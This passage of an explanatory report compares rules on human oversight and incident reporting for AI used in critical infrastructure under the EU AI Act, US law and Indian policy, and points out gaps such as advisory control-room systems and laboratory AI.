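The exemption for older systems matters more than the delay. A supplier that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Industrial equipment lasts so long that a controller installed in November 2027 could stay outside the rules until about 2040. Systems that public authorities use, however, must comply by August 2030.

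This exemption spares operators from replacing equipment that works. It also gives suppliers a reason to avoid major redesigns, which is a problem when an AI model loses accuracy as conditions change.

### What oversight and reporting the Act demands

The Act's rules on human oversight, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, require that a high-risk system let its supervisors understand its limits, notice malfunctions and override its output. Supervisors must also be able to stop the system in a way that leads to a safe state, which requires more than a simple off switch. The system must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias.

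Making people aware of automation bias is a weak remedy, because even experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions. The legal study *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers, the companies that supply AI systems, and neglects the design and working conditions that produce the bias. The Act sets no minimum time for a decision and does not require a second source of information. Its only firm rule of this kind requires two people to confirm certain biometric identifications, and no similar rule applies to commands that could cut off a city's power.

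artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* requires a provider to tell the authorities about a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Before informing them, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation. This reporting duty covers only high-risk systems, so it will have little effect on infrastructure until the classification rules start in December 2027.

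Many AI incidents will be reported under laws other than the AI Act. Where a provider already has equivalent reporting duties, the AI Act requires it to report only violations of fundamental rights. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Commission's draft guidance applies this exemption to critical infrastructure covered by NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but a report of a network incident may omit an AI model's part in it. The exemption also makes the AI Act's two-day deadline for reporting infrastructure incidents much less important.

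### Reporting rules in the United States and India

The United States has no equivalent federal law. CISA's guidance on AI in industrial plants is voluntary, and incident reporting follows each sector's rules. Medical device makers must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, and utilities must report large losses of supply to the Department of Energy, whatever the cause. California requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the law does not cover plants that use these models.

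India had no general AI law as of September 2025 and no clear plan for one, according to *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025). India has extensive rules on cybersecurity and data protection, but the study finds them inadequate for new AI risks. The study recommends adding AI incidents to the existing telecommunications rules, because voluntary, general-purpose databases lead to under-reporting in critical infrastructure.

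| Rule | Who reports | Main deadline | Covers an AI malfunction without an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI | 15 days | Yes, with exceptions |
| US crash-reporting order for automated driving | Makers and operators | 5 days for serious crashes | Yes |
| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | Infrastructure operators | 72 hours | Probably not |
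| India's cybersecurity directions of 2022 | Companies and public bodies | 6 hours | Generally not |

The cybersecurity rules set the shortest reporting deadlines, but they are aimed at intruders. The US act, for example, defines an incident as something that happens "without lawful authority", which does not easily describe a mistake an AI agent makes while using its own login. The crash-reporting order is the best model for other sectors, because it requires crashes to be reported whether or not anyone has established that the software was at fault.

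### Uses that no binding AI rule covers

The largest gap in the EU's infrastructure rules is for AI that only forecasts, warns or recommends in a control room. The rules also exclude safety components at utilities that aren't designated "critical". They don't cover tools used solely for cybersecurity either, although hurried fixes for flaws found by AI probably contributed to the banking outages of November 2026.

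The AI Act also excludes military systems and AI built solely for scientific research. An AI model designed only to choose experiments in an automated laboratory could therefore fall outside the Act, leaving workplace safety law as the main protection. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as GPT-5, but these do not cover which chemicals a laboratory robot may mix.

No US federal rule specifically governs an AI agent that controls a chemical plant. Plants with large amounts of dangerous chemicals must assess changes to their technology before making them, and a new AI controller would presumably count. It is less clear whether a plant must repeat the assessment each time a supplier updates the model.

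Extending the full high-risk requirements to every advisory system would be expensive and hard to justify on present evidence. Requiring reports of serious errors by these systems would cost much less and would produce records of the failures that news-based databases are most likely to miss.
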